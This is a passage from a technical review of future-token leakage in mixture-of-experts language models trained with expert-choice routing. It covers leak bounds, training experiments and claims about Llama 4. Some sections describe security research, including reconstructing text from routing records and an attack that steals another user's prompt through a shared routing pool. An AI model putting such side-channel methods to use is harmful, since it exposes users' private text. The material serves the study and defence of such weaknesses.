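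The proof does not address ties. 苏剑林 treats them as negligible when deriving a similar rule in another 2026 part of *MoE World Tour*, but they may be common with 16-bit scores. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Sun and colleagues mention, has only 128 distinct values from 0.5 up to 1, so in a pool of thousands of tokens several will often have exactly the cutoff score, and the expert may have room for only some of them. The way a program breaks ties can matter in practice. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack on expert choice, "MoE Tiebreak Leakage", that uses token dropping as a side channel within a batch.

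The theorem is easy to repair if the program accepts tied tokens from left to right. The advice must then also include how many tied tokens to accept, a number from 1 to k. The program can decide whether to accept a tied token by counting the tied tokens before it. This adds at most log₂ k bits, for a total of b + log₂ k. With a pool of 512 and k = 64, a 16-bit cutoff gives at most 22 bits per expert instead of 16. The limit now grows logarithmically with the pool, so the leak per token still shrinks towards zero.

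### Reaching the count with unlimited precision

If scores can have any number of digits, the cutoff can take infinitely many values and the theorem puts no limit on the leak. Sun and colleagues show that the leak can then be as large as the number of assignments allows. Their construction works like a binary search, in which each token's score tests whether the cutoff lies above or below it.

Suppose the cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The first token scores 0.5, the midpoint. If the expert takes it, the cutoff is at most 0.5, and the next token scores 0.25. If the expert skips it, the cutoff is higher than 0.5, and the next token scores 0.75. Every later token likewise scores the midpoint of the interval that remains. With four tokens and room for two, there are six possible selections:

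| Tokens taken | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |

In each row, the expert takes the two tokens with the highest scores, so all six rows are valid results of expert choice. The second and third rows have the same scores for the first three tokens, but the expert takes token 3 in one and skips it in the other, only because token 4's score differs.

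Six labels are necessary because, by the pigeonhole principle, two rows would share a label if there were only five. Those two rows would have identical scores up to and including the first position where their selections differ, since a token's score depends only on the selections before it. A causal procedure would therefore receive the same scores and the same label for both rows and make the same decision at that position, which would be wrong for one of them. Six labels are also sufficient, since each label can name one selection. The leakage is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

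The same argument works for any N and k, so the leakage of a single expert with unlimited precision is exactly log₂ C(N, k). Wang and colleagues had calculated the total information an assignment could carry, and the construction shows that all of it can be about future tokens.

The construction also depends heavily on the precision of the scores. Each comparison halves the interval, so the scores need about one more binary digit for each token, and a pool of 512 tokens would need scores with hundreds of binary digits. The scores would also have to fall at the midpoints, and nothing in ordinary training would make them do that.

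A pool of N tokens has only 2ᴺ subsets in total, so log₂ C(N, k) can never exceed N. When each expert takes a fixed share of the pool, it grows roughly in proportion to N. With a share of 1/8, it is 274 bits for a pool of 512 tokens and 4,447 bits for a pool of 8,192, an increase by a factor of 16.2 for 16 times as many tokens. Growth as N log N would have given a factor of 23. The appendix therefore needs correcting where Sun and colleagues write that log₂ C(N, k) is O(N log N), call the leak superlinear in the number of tokens, and say that their construction makes the bound tight. This error affects neither the theorem nor the proof of the lower bound, and the appendix's formula for bits per token is correct.

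### Adding up the layers

Both calculations treat the scores that enter a layer as given. In a network with several expert-choice layers, this assumption is safe only for the first. The second layer computes its scores from vectors that the first layer's routing has affected, so a score at position t may depend on later tokens.

To bound the leak for the whole network, we add the advice one layer at a time. Given the first layer's cutoffs, its output at position t depends only on those cutoffs and the tokens up to t, and so do the second layer's scores. Once we add the second layer's cutoffs to the advice, that layer's output also depends only on the advice and the tokens up to t. The same argument applies to each later layer. With L layers of E experts, the advice totals at most L · E · b bits per pool.

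In Wang and colleagues' example, with 9 layers, 16 experts and 16-bit cutoffs, this is 9 · 16 · 16 = 2,304 bits per pool. The actual amount may be much lower, because cutoffs in different layers may carry the same information about the text.

### The effect of pool size

The 2,304-bit limit applies to the whole pool, so the limit per token falls as the pool grows, while the number of assignments per token hardly changes.

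| Tokens in the pool | Count of assignments (bits per token) | Limit with 16-bit cutoffs, no ties | Limit with ties accepted left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 77 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 2,048 | 78 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 8,192 | 78 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The apparent contradiction arises because the count of assignments assumes a network with unlimited precision. With 16-bit scores, the limit is at least twelve times lower, even in the smallest of these pools.

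The limit also applies to the training loss. Suppose the advice for a pool has M possible values. For each value, one could run a copy of the network that uses that advice from the start, then average the probabilities that the copies give to the whole text. This average is a causal predictor because none of the copies looks ahead. One copy has the correct advice and reproduces the leaky network's predictions, so the average gives the text at least 1/M of the probability that the leaky network gives it. The average's total loss is therefore at most log₂ M bits higher than the leaky network's. This means a leaky network cannot beat the best possible causal predictor by more than the number of leaked bits, even though nobody could run 2²³⁰⁴ copies in practice. A practical causal model falls short of that predictor, so a leak could in principle reduce its loss by more than this limit.

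For scale, Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without this leak, and it reached a perplexity of 9.50, or a loss of 3.25 bits per token. A limit of 4.5 bits exceeds the entire loss, so it rules out nothing. A limit of 1.1 bits is about a third of the loss, and 0.28 bits is about 9%.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of experts. The same model has 64 routed experts in each of its 9 layers, four times as many as in the example. Under expert choice with 16-bit cutoffs, the limits for the three pool sizes would be 18, 4.5 and 1.1 bits per token. Storing scores in 32 bits would double these limits. A developer therefore can't judge whether a pool of 2,048 tokens is safe without also considering the number of experts and the precision of the scores.

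Larger pools also make the cutoff more stable, which the theorem does not take into account. Sun and colleagues note that the cutoff's standard deviation across batches is proportional to 1/√N, because each token has less influence in a larger pool. Going from 512 tokens to 8,192 reduces it to a quarter. If the cutoff stays within a narrow range, most of its 16 bits are the same in every pool and convey no information. Each fourfold increase in the pool halves the range, so the cutoff can convey roughly one bit less.

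苏剑林 considers a bias for each expert, which the program calculates from a whole batch, typically of a million tokens or more. If the program used these biases to route the same batch, the theorem would apply, because the biases are a list of stored numbers. With 9 layers, 16 experts and 16-bit biases, a batch of a million tokens would leak at most 0.0023 bits per token. 苏剑林 agrees that very little could leak, but advises against taking the risk with large models because they can amplify any tiny bug. The post includes no experiment to support this advice, but the advice is easy to follow, since the program can route each batch with the biases from earlier ones.

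### Why a small average can still matter

The theorem limits the total leak for a pool but does not require it to be spread evenly. If all 2,304 bits were used to identify tokens completely, at 15 bits each, they would be enough for about 150 tokens. That is 30% of a pool of 512 tokens, 7% of a pool of 2,048 and 2% of a pool of 8,192.

An uneven spread is also more plausible than an even one. Many tokens are nearly certain from the context, such as the second half of a common word, so a hint about them saves almost nothing. The loss comes mostly from positions where several continuations are plausible. If a leak saved 5 bits at one position in 20 and nothing elsewhere, the average saving would be 0.25 bits per token, which is within the limit for a pool of 8,192. When generating text, such a model would make mistakes at the positions where the choice of word matters most.

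The average can also mislead when some texts affect the cutoffs more than others. A passage with many unusual tokens may shift several experts' cutoffs at once, while most passages leave them near their usual values. An average over a large corpus would then hide a substantial leak in a few texts.

### The same measure for dropped tokens

Sun and colleagues apply their definition only to expert choice. The bounds below follow from applying it to the token-choice dropping rules described earlier, and are not in their paper. The numbers are for one of 16 experts, with a pool of 512 tokens.

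| Rule for a full expert | What a causal procedure needs to know | Limit per expert (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, one expert per token | Nothing | 0 |
| First come in two passes, two experts per token | Places left after all the first choices | 6 |
| Random order | The cutoff in a list of random priorities | 9 |
| Highest score first, one expert per token | The cutoff score | 16, without ties |

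First come, first served with one expert per token needs no advice, because it is already causal.

In the two-pass algorithm of Lepikhin and colleagues, only the second pass depends on later tokens. A token gets a place with its second-choice expert if the number of earlier tokens with the same second choice is smaller than the number of places that expert has left after the first pass. The number of places left is the only information from the future, and it ranges from 0 to the expert's capacity. If the capacity is 64, there are 65 possible values, or about 6 bits. Over 9 layers of 16 experts, this comes to at most 1.7 bits per token, so a rule that looks almost causal can have a leakage limit comparable to that of expert choice in a larger pool.

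For score-based dropping, the advice is again a cutoff. If the expert is not over capacity, the cutoff can be the lowest possible score, which lets in every token that chose the expert. The worst case is therefore the same as for expert choice, but the average can be much lower when overflow is rare. If an expert overflows in one pool out of 20, it takes 0.29 bits on average to convey whether it has overflowed, and 16 more bits to convey the cutoff when it has. The average is then about 1.1 bits per pool instead of 16.

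The definition assumes a rule that always makes the same selection from the same scores. Random dropping can be made to fit if the program draws a random priority for every token in advance, independently of the text, and the full expert takes the tokens with the highest priorities. These priorities then serve as the scores. The cutoff must be one of the 512 priorities or a value that admits every token, so 513 labels are enough and the limit is 9 bits.

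That limit greatly overstates what a model could learn, because it assumes a reader who knows all the random priorities. In the earlier example, where a fourth token may join three others in competing for two places, such a reader would learn for certain whether the fourth token chose the expert if its priority was high enough to win a place, and would learn nothing otherwise. This averages half a bit. Without the priorities, the number of places won by the other three tokens gave only 0.31 bits. The gap between the 9-bit limit and the useful information should be far wider in a pool of hundreds of tokens.

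## Experiments: do models use the leak?

Under the limits in the previous section, a leak could carry several bits per token or almost nothing, depending on the size of the pool and the number of experts. Three training studies provide most of the evidence on whether models learn to use it. Only one shows a clear sign of leakage, in routing pools shorter than a single text.

### An abnormal drop in loss

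Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter expert-choice model on 100 billion tokens, using routing pools of 8,192, 2,048 and 512 tokens. Each training sequence had 2,048 tokens, so the pools held four sequences, one sequence and a quarter of a sequence, respectively. Any leak should be easiest to use in the smallest pool, where each token has the most influence on the cutoffs and competes only with nearby tokens.

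With pools of 512, the loss was about 10% lower than with the larger pools, a bigger improvement than a change in routing would normally bring. In the same paper, tripling the parameters from 1 billion to 3 billion and doubling the training data from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens lowered the loss by only 8%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether leakage caused the drop by shuffling the tokens within each batch before dividing them into pools of 512. The shuffle changed which tokens competed for an expert but not the order of the text in the attention layers, and the abnormal drop disappeared.

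Shuffling is a good control because it keeps the pool size and the perfect balance between experts but breaks most of the connection between a pool and any one text. The batches for the 1-billion-parameter model contained 1,152 sequences, so in a randomly drawn pool of 512 tokens, a token has on average 0.4 competitors from its own sequence, compared with 511 when the pool is a continuous stretch of text. After shuffling, the cutoffs therefore carry almost no information about the words that follow.

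Leakage is still the best explanation for the lower loss, although shuffling also changes the mix of subjects in a pool. A continuous stretch of text usually has one subject, and the experts' cutoffs adapt to it, whereas a shuffled pool contains many. Perhaps this adaptation, rather than hints about particular words, lowered the loss. But the cutoffs at the beginning of the stretch already reflect the subject of the rest, so the adaptation would itself be partly a leak. The results of Sun and colleagues, described below, also suggest that, apart from any leakage, taking a pool from a single text raises the training loss.

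A 10% drop is about 0.3 bits per token for models of this size, far below the leak's theoretical limit. If the 2-billion-parameter model had as many experts and layers as the 1-billion-parameter one, that limit is the 18 bits per token given earlier, and the model gained less than 2% of it. This fits the earlier argument that training improves how well a model reads the cue but not how well the routing conveys it.

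*Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routing rule that compares scores across a whole sequence in training. The paper notes that the rule is not causal, but says it leaks no "differentiable information" about future tokens because the selection has no gradient. That agrees with the earlier analysis of hard cutoffs, but the shuffling experiment suggests that a model can use the leak without such a gradient.

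Wang and colleagues did not test the 512-token model with causal routing, so their result shows how much the leak helped in training but not how much it would have hurt in generation. They also ran the comparison at only one model size, so it does not show whether larger models would use the leak more.

### Instability in larger models

An earlier observation suggests that models might use the leak. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with up to 512 experts and 200 billion parameters to measure how performance grows with size. S-BASE, one of their three routing methods, scores each token for each expert, as token choice does, but then adjusts the scores to balance the load. An algorithm calculates one correction for each expert, which lowers the scores of popular experts relative to those of unpopular ones.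 Each token goes to the expert with the highest corrected score.

The corrections depend on all the tokens in the pool, including later ones. Suppose an early token scores 0.52 for expert A and 0.48 for expert B. If many later tokens also score higher for A, the correction for A may push the early token to B. Otherwise, the early token stays with A. Its route therefore gives some information about later tokens' scores, much as a cutoff does in expert choice.

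The argument about advice bits also applies here. Once the corrections are known, each token's route depends only on its own scores, so the corrections can serve as the advice. With 512 experts, 32-bit corrections and a pool of one 2,048-token sequence, the limit would be 8 bits per token for each routed layer. In the actual experiments, each pool was one processor's share of the batch, because Clark and colleagues ran the algorithm separately on every processor to save time.

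Before the reassignment, Clark and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the whole batch across the processors. They report that without shuffling, training became unstable at larger scales. They hypothesize that the reassignment opens a "subtle side channel" through which information travels backwards in time, and that larger models exploit it until their validation loss diverges. Shuffling would then help by filling each pool with irrelevant tokens. Shuffling did eliminate the instability, but they say that "further work is needed to confirm this theory".

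A rising validation loss points to leakage only if validation removed some of the cue. If validation used the same routing as training, a leak should have lowered the validation loss. Clark and colleagues mention one difference: in training, experts dropped tokens beyond twice their average load, whereas in evaluation every token could go to the expert the router chose for it. If evaluation also left out the corrections, or grouped the texts differently, the mismatch would have been larger.

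The instability may also have a cause other than a leak. A processor that holds only a few texts has to spread similar tokens evenly over all the experts, so many tokens go to experts that suit them badly. Shuffling gives every processor a more varied mixture of tokens, which removes this problem as well as the leak. The training loss in the unstable runs could help separate the two explanations. If it kept falling while the validation loss rose, the model was probably relying on something that validation lacked. If both losses rose, ordinary instability is more likely. The paper describes these runs only briefly in an appendix, without loss curves or model sizes, so it is mainly useful here as a warning that a leak that looks harmless in a small model may be harmful in a large one.

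### A sweep of pool sizes

Sun and colleagues measured the same model's loss under training-time routing and under causal routing, a comparison missing from the other two studies. Their main model has 575 million parameters, of which 195 million are active for a typical token. Each of its 11 MoE layers has a shared expert that processes every token and 16 routed experts, one of which, on average, processes a given token. They trained versions of the model on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with expert-choice pools ranging from 2,048 tokens (one sequence) to about 512,000 (a whole batch).

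For evaluation, they replaced each pool's own cutoffs with a running average of the cutoffs from training. An expert processes a token if the token's score exceeds this fixed average, so later tokens cannot affect the decision. The table gives losses in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and scores on CORE, a set of language tasks where higher is better.

| Pool size (tokens) | Training loss | Loss with causal routing | Gap | CORE score |
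|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 2.874 | 2.910 | 0.036 | 17.9 |
| 8k | 2.844 | 2.845 | 0.001 | 18.8 |
| 64k | 2.836 | 2.841 | 0.005 | 18.8 |
| 512k | 2.840 | 2.843 | 0.003 | 19.9 |

Only the gap at 2k stands out. Clark and colleagues found that runs of a 130-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed ended up as much as 0.01 apart, which gives a rough idea of the noise in such figures. By that measure, the three larger pools are indistinguishable from one another, and their gaps from zero.

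A gap of 0.036 is small, but it is enough to change which design looks better. A token-choice model of the same size reached a validation loss of 2.893. Expert choice with small pools looks better than the token-choice model if judged by its training loss of 2.874, but it is worse with causal routing, where its loss is 2.910.

At the largest pool size, any advantage from looking ahead seems to have been very small. Sun and colleagues also trained a model that switched to fixed routing thresholds after an initial phase of expert choice, so it could not look ahead for most of its training. Its loss was 2.844, compared with a training loss of 2.840 for expert choice with 512k pools.

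Sun and colleagues attribute the gap at 2k to noise, not leakage. A small pool gives a rough estimate of the cutoff across all texts. Suppose an expert's cutoff would be 0.70 over the whole training set, but is 0.80 in a recipe and 0.60 in a contract because of the words they contain. A token that scores 0.75 goes through the expert in the contract but not in the recipe. This noise makes training less efficient. With a fixed cutoff of 0.70, the token goes through the expert in both texts, and the recipe gets more computation than similar texts got in training. Later layers then receive vectors unlike those they learned from.

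Another of their measurements supports this account. They recorded which experts processed a fixed set of tokens at different points in training. These assignments changed more in the model with 2k pools than in the threshold model, as one would expect if the first model's router was learning from noisy decisions.

### Why small pools gave opposite results

Wang and colleagues found an unusually low training loss in small pools, and Sun and colleagues found a higher one, but the two groups meant different things by "small".

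| | Wang and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | up to 200 billion | 575 million |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 130 billion | 10 billion |
| Sequence length | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per layer | 64 in the 1- and 3-billion models | 2 to 512 | 16 |
| Pool | 512 to 8,192 tokens | one processor's share of a batch | 2k to 512k tokens |
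| Loss reported with causal routing | no | no figures for the unstable runs | yes |
| Shuffled pools | yes | yes | no |

The smallest pool Sun and colleagues tried was one full sequence, four times the size at which Wang and colleagues saw the abnormal drop. Neither group saw an unusually low loss at the two sizes they both tested, about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, so their results don't contradict each other.

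The limit on the leak also grows with the number of experts. Sun and colleagues' model had 11 layers of 16 experts and 16-bit cutoffs, so it could leak at most 1.4 bits per token in its smallest pools. If Wang and colleagues' model had 64 experts per layer, as related models did, its limit with 512-token pools was about 13 times higher. Their model was also larger and trained on ten times as much text, so it had more opportunity to learn what the cutoffs mean.

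A small pool lets more information about later tokens through, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes the cutoffs noisier, which raises the loss. The noise evidently outweighed any leak at 2,048 tokens in Sun and colleagues' model, while the leak outweighed the noise at 512 in Wang and colleagues' model.

Between these extremes, the two effects could cancel out, and the loss curve would look normal even though the model was relying on the leak. This could have happened in the 2,048-token runs of Wang and colleagues, whose training loss looked normal. Only a measurement with causal routing would reveal this reliance. The higher training loss that Sun and colleagues found at 2k also does not rule out a leak, since the loss might have been even higher without one.

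The gap between training and causal evaluation cannot distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict that it shrinks as the pool grows. The limit on the leak per token falls in inverse proportion to the pool size, and the noise in a cutoff falls in inverse proportion to its square root. In Sun and colleagues' data, almost the entire gap disappears between pool sizes of 2k and 8k. Over the same range, the pool goes from one text to four, which weakens the link between a text and its own cutoffs and also makes the cutoffs more typical of text in general.

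### A large gap without a training advantage

*SonicMoE* (2025), a paper mainly about making MoE layers run faster, trained several models with expert choice and then evaluated them with token choice. The results show how large a gap can become when the routing rule changes between training and evaluation. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Experts used per token | Token choice, training | Expert choice, training | Expert choice, evaluated with token choice | The same after fine-tuning a token-choice router |
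|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8 of 64 | 16.04 | 16.25 | 17.23 | 16.40 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 of 128 | 13.50 | 14.41 | 17.37 | 14.90 |
| 1.8 billion | 8 of 256 | 13.51 | 14.92 | 19.82 | 15.01 |

In the largest model, perplexity rose by a third when the routing changed. The paper attributes the worse evaluation results of expert-choice models to future-token leakage, but their training losses count against this explanation, despite the size of the perplexity increase. A model that benefits from a leak should have an unusually low training loss, and these models had a higher training loss than their token-choice counterparts. The same was true of two other models in the comparison.

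Fine-tuning a token-choice router removed most of the gap, which suggests that the gap arose mainly because the experts had learned to work with tokens selected by one rule and then received tokens selected by another. If the rest of the network had come to depend heavily on information about later tokens, a new router alone would probably not have fixed the problem, since no causal router can supply that information. The evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning may also teach a model to stop relying on such information. The fine-tuned models also remained worse than the token-choice ones, and the comparison does not show why.

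The pools in these experiments were large. The average load per expert implies about 16,000 to 33,000 tokens per pool, if each expert chose from everything its processor handled at once. Sun and colleagues found almost no gap at such sizes when they evaluated with fixed cutoffs. How a developer makes an expert-choice model causal can therefore matter much more than the leak itself, and a large training-generation gap is evidence of leakage only if the causal rule closely approximates the one used in training.

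### The missing control

An experiment to separate leakage from noise would have to vary both whether the pool contains continuous or shuffled text and whether the evaluation uses training-time or causal routing. The three training studies and *SonicMoE* do not test all four combinations.

| Small pools made of | Loss with training-time routing | Loss with causal routing |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous text | Wang and colleagues (512 and 2,048 tokens), Sun and colleagues (2,048) | Sun and colleagues (2,048) |
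| Shuffled tokens | Wang and colleagues (512) | not reported |

Shuffled pools of the same size should nearly eliminate the gap if leakage causes it, but leave much of it if the cause is noise from estimating a cutoff with few tokens. Ideally the comparison would include pools of 512 tokens, where the abnormal drop appeared, and continuous pools of that size evaluated causally. The causal evaluation would show for the first time how much worse generation gets in exchange for the 10% gain in training.

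Shuffling is an imperfect control here because it also makes pools more alike, which removes the noise that comes from differences between texts. A stricter control would route each text with cutoffs taken from a different text's pool. Those cutoffs would vary just as much but carry no information about the text being routed.

In the 512-token runs, comparing the loss at different positions could help distinguish a leak from the effect of noisy cutoffs. At the last position of each pool, the next token belongs to the following pool and cannot have influenced any cutoff so far. A leak should therefore lower the loss at earlier positions in each pool but not at positions 512, 1,024 and 1,536, whereas noisy cutoffs would affect these positions too. Wang and colleagues report only the average loss over all positions.

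An ordinary validation set cannot replace these controls, because a leak lowers the loss there too. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which proposes a routine check for causality in several kinds of sequence model, notes that leakage can also improve benchmark scores that depend on the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. Developers use these losses and scores to choose between designs, so they can prefer a leaky architecture well before anyone generates text with it.

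### What routes reveal to an outside reader

Two security studies show that routing can expose a lot of text, but they are not evidence that models exploit the leak in training.

Nuriyev and Kulp designed their reconstruction experiment to show how much someone could learn about a text by seeing only its routes. This person could be the operator of a computer that runs part of a model for other people, or someone who infers the experts' activity from a processor's power consumption. Nuriyev and Kulp trained their decoders on the routes of 100 million tokens of web text.

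A small network given one token's record at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. On text outside its training data, a transformer given the records of all 32 tokens in a passage reached the 91.2% mentioned earlier, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time. Replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones made the reconstruction worse but did not prevent it. The results apply to short passages and complete records from a known model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another.

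A model can exploit a leak only if a network can learn to read routes, but that alone is not enough. The decoder described earlier recovered the tokens being routed, which the model already has as input. It could also use the routes of later tokens in the passage, and it was built only to read routes, whereas a language model would have to learn to read them as a by-product of predicting text. A relevant experiment would use an expert-choice model and measure how much better a decoder predicts the next token from the text and routes up to the current position than from the text alone.

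*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* describes a leak between users whose requests share an expert-choice pool. The requests compete for places, as in the attack by Hayes and colleagues, but here the attacker tries to read another user's message rather than spoil the model's answer to it. That message affects the output the attacker receives, so the attacker can work it out piece by piece by submitting many guesses and comparing the outputs. In the paper's test, the method recovered 996 of 1,000 messages in full.

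The conditions favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the model, controlled the arrangement of the batch, and could have the same hidden message processed repeatedly. The messages were common English words spelled out letter by letter, and the model was only the first two blocks of Mixtral. The paper presents the attack as a first demonstration of a new type of weakness, not as a practical threat to existing services. Wen and colleagues nevertheless cite the risk of leaks between users as a reason to let tokens compete only within one sequence. That would protect users from one another, but during training, earlier and later tokens of the same text would still compete.

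In this attack, information passes from one person's text to another's rather than from later words to earlier ones, and the attacker extracts it by deliberate search. The model does not need to have learned anything about the channel. Mixtral was developed with token choice, and the researchers switched it to expert choice only for the test, so its weights could not have adapted to such a leak.

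## What is reported of Llama 4 and Gemini 2

The experiments above used research models. The evidence for large commercial models is an article by a research firm and a blog post that repeats rumours. Both discuss Meta's Llama 4, which disappointed many people when it was released in April 2025. The blog post also mentions Google's Gemini 2 Pro.

### Two accounts of Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. According to *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes on the family, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

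In *Meta Superintelligence*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) list four likely causes of Behemoth's failure: expert choice, chunked attention, poor data and badly coordinated scaling experiments. They write that Meta switched from expert choice to token choice (TC) partway through the run, and that the resulting drop in performance left the model "meaningfully worse than a model fully trained on TC".

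They mention causality only to explain why a model cannot keep using expert choice over whole sequences when it generates text. They attribute the harm to the resulting switch in routing and to how few tokens each expert can choose among during generation, not to leakage.

The claim about leakage comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of the SemiAnalysis article). In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (May 2026), he explains how expert choice breaks causality and adds, "Rumor is that this explains why Llama 4 was underwhelming."

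Only people with access to Meta's training records could confirm either account. The SemiAnalysis article cites people in Meta's infrastructure organisation for the name of a computing cluster, but it gives no source for the change of router. Even an insider would have struggled to show that the model ended up worse than one trained on token choice throughout, because a direct comparison would have needed a second run of Behemoth's size. The judgement probably rests on smaller models or on a forecast.

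Dwarkesh Patel heard his account from someone he does not name, ten months after the SemiAnalysis article. It may be a retelling of that article, so it does not count as independent confirmation. The same post also describes a bug said to have slowed the training of GPT-4, in which a sum of many ones in 16-bit arithmetic gets stuck at 1,024, but in the standard 16-bit format it would get stuck at 2,048. The mistake doesn't affect his point about rounding, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of a second-hand technical story.

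### What Meta has published

The released Llama 4 models use token-choice routing that drops no tokens, so their routing is causal and cannot leak information from later tokens. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), each token in Maverick's MoE layers goes to a shared expert and to one of 128 routed experts. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, a blog post by engineers who built software for running Llama 4, describes the rule in both Scout and Maverick as "dropless token-choice routing" with one routed expert per token.

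This doesn't establish how Meta trained them, because a developer can train a model with one routing rule and release it with another. Meta's announcement doesn't mention expert choice or a change of router, and Meta was still training Behemoth when it published the announcement.

Meta's researchers had used expert choice before Llama 4. In *MoMa*, Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models on mixed text and images, using an early-fusion design like the one Meta later described for Llama 4. Each expert took the highest-scoring tokens in a batch. They wrote that this "compromises causality", and trained a second set of routers to select tokens during generation without using later ones. So at least some people at Meta understood the problem the year before Llama 4 came out.

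Public code gives a weaker hint. In October 2024, developers discussed a draft MoE design for torchtune, a fine-tuning library built on PyTorch, which Meta created. The draft includes both token-choice and expert-choice routing, and its expert-choice router ranks all the tokens in a batch together. Its author remarks that generation always uses token choice "even if training uses EC" (expert choice). A reviewer found the ranking step "a bit fishy" and wanted to rule out information leakage in decoder models. *[prototype] Expert Parallel* (tianyu-l, 2024), a December proposal for the training library torchtitan, adapts the expert-choice code and lists token choice under "Not considering". Neither discussion mentions Llama 4.

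Together, these documents make it plausible that Meta trained Behemoth with expert choice, but they don't support the claim that leakage spoiled it.

### Could a leak in Behemoth have reached the released models?

Most people who found Llama 4 underwhelming had tried Scout or Maverick, which had their own training runs, since Behemoth never came out. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public information, gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. If the leak was only in Behemoth, it could have affected Scout and Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns.

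Distillation from a leaky teacher may do little harm. In the example with "tea" and "wine", the teacher gives 99% to whichever word follows. A student without the cue cannot match both targets, so its best prediction is their average, which is the correct 50% for each word.

If the teacher had instead learned to rely on the cue and then produced its targets under causal routing, it would give "tea" 99% in both cases, and the student would copy the mistake. Meta writes that it distilled Maverick from Behemoth, computing the targets for most of Maverick's data during Behemoth's own pretraining and running Behemoth separately on data added later. If the first set of targets came from Behemoth's ordinary training passes, the cue was still present, and only the later data could have passed on this error. Meta's distillation loss also included the true next tokens, which would have moved the student's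 predictions back towards the correct frequencies.

This argument is an inference from Meta's description and depends on the teacher's probabilities being accurate when the cue is present. Patel and colleagues also think that distillation let the smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's architectural flaws.

### Changing routers partway through

Switching a model from expert choice to token choice can damage it even if it has no leak. In the following invented example, each expert has room for two tokens under expert choice, and each token picks one expert under token choice.

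| Token | Score for expert A | Score for expert B | Expert choice | Token choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | B | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B | A |

Every score for B is lower than every score for A. This makes no difference under expert choice, but under token choice every token goes to A and none go to B. After the switch, A therefore receives tokens 3 and 4, which are unlike the tokens it has been processing.

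A developer can fix this fault by adding 0.5 to every score for B when choosing routes, which restores the original assignment. But no such correction can reproduce expert choice when it gives some tokens several experts and others none. After a switch to one expert per token, tokens that had several experts lose some of the computation they had in training, and tokens that had none get an expert's output, which later layers never received for such tokens in training.

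Further training can adapt the network to the new routes, though perhaps not completely. In the *SonicMoE* experiments, fine-tuning a new router undid most of the damage from a change of routing rule, but the models remained worse than those trained with token choice from the start. That fits what SemiAnalysis reports. Patel and colleagues also write that most expert-choice models need to finish their training with token choice, so Meta may have planned the switch. How much the switch hurt performance would depend on how Meta adjusted the scores and how much training remained, and neither is public.

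Training loss would rise at the switch whether Behemoth lost a leaked cue it relied on or its experts merely received unfamiliar tokens, so the rise would not show whether the model had been using a leak. The loss before the switch would be more informative. If it was well below the loss extrapolated from Meta's smaller token-choice models for the same amount of computation, a leak would be a serious possibility, and part of the apparent drop in performance would come from losing an advantage that the model never had in generation.

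### Other explanations for Llama 4's weakness

A numerical example illustrates Patel and colleagues' point about generation. In their example of a training pass, 16 sequences of about 8,000 tokens form a pool of about 128,000 tokens. With 16 experts, as in Behemoth, and one routed expert per token on average, each expert takes about 8,000 tokens. When the model later generates text for 32 conversations at once, the pool at each step has 32 tokens and each expert takes two. Whether an expert processes a token then depends heavily on the content of the other 31 conversations.

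This happens only if the model still uses expert choice during generation. If Meta had already switched Behemoth to token choice, the small pools may explain the switch, but they did not separately harm the finished model.

Chunked attention is a rival explanation unrelated to routing. It divides a text into blocks and lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in its own block, which saves memory. If the blocks are 1,000 tokens long, token 1,001 cannot attend to token 1,000 in these layers. Behemoth also had some layers with attention across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think it had too few and struggled with reasoning that ran past the end of a block. They suspect that Meta lacked the long-context tests to reveal this. A model with this fault would do worst on long texts, whereas a routing leak could also harm predictions in short ones.

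According to the same article, Meta also switched during the run from public data to the output of its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean and deduplicate. If the data and the router changed at around the same time, even Meta's engineers might have found it hard to separate the effects.

Meta also describes other changes from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Llama 4 was the first Llama family with MoE layers and the first trained on text and images together from the start. Meta also revised its post-training methods and trained Behemoth in 8-bit arithmetic. *Llama 4: The Challenges of Creating a Frontier-Level LLM* notes that Chameleon, an earlier Meta model with a similar mixed-input design, was less stable in training than text-only models and harder to scale.

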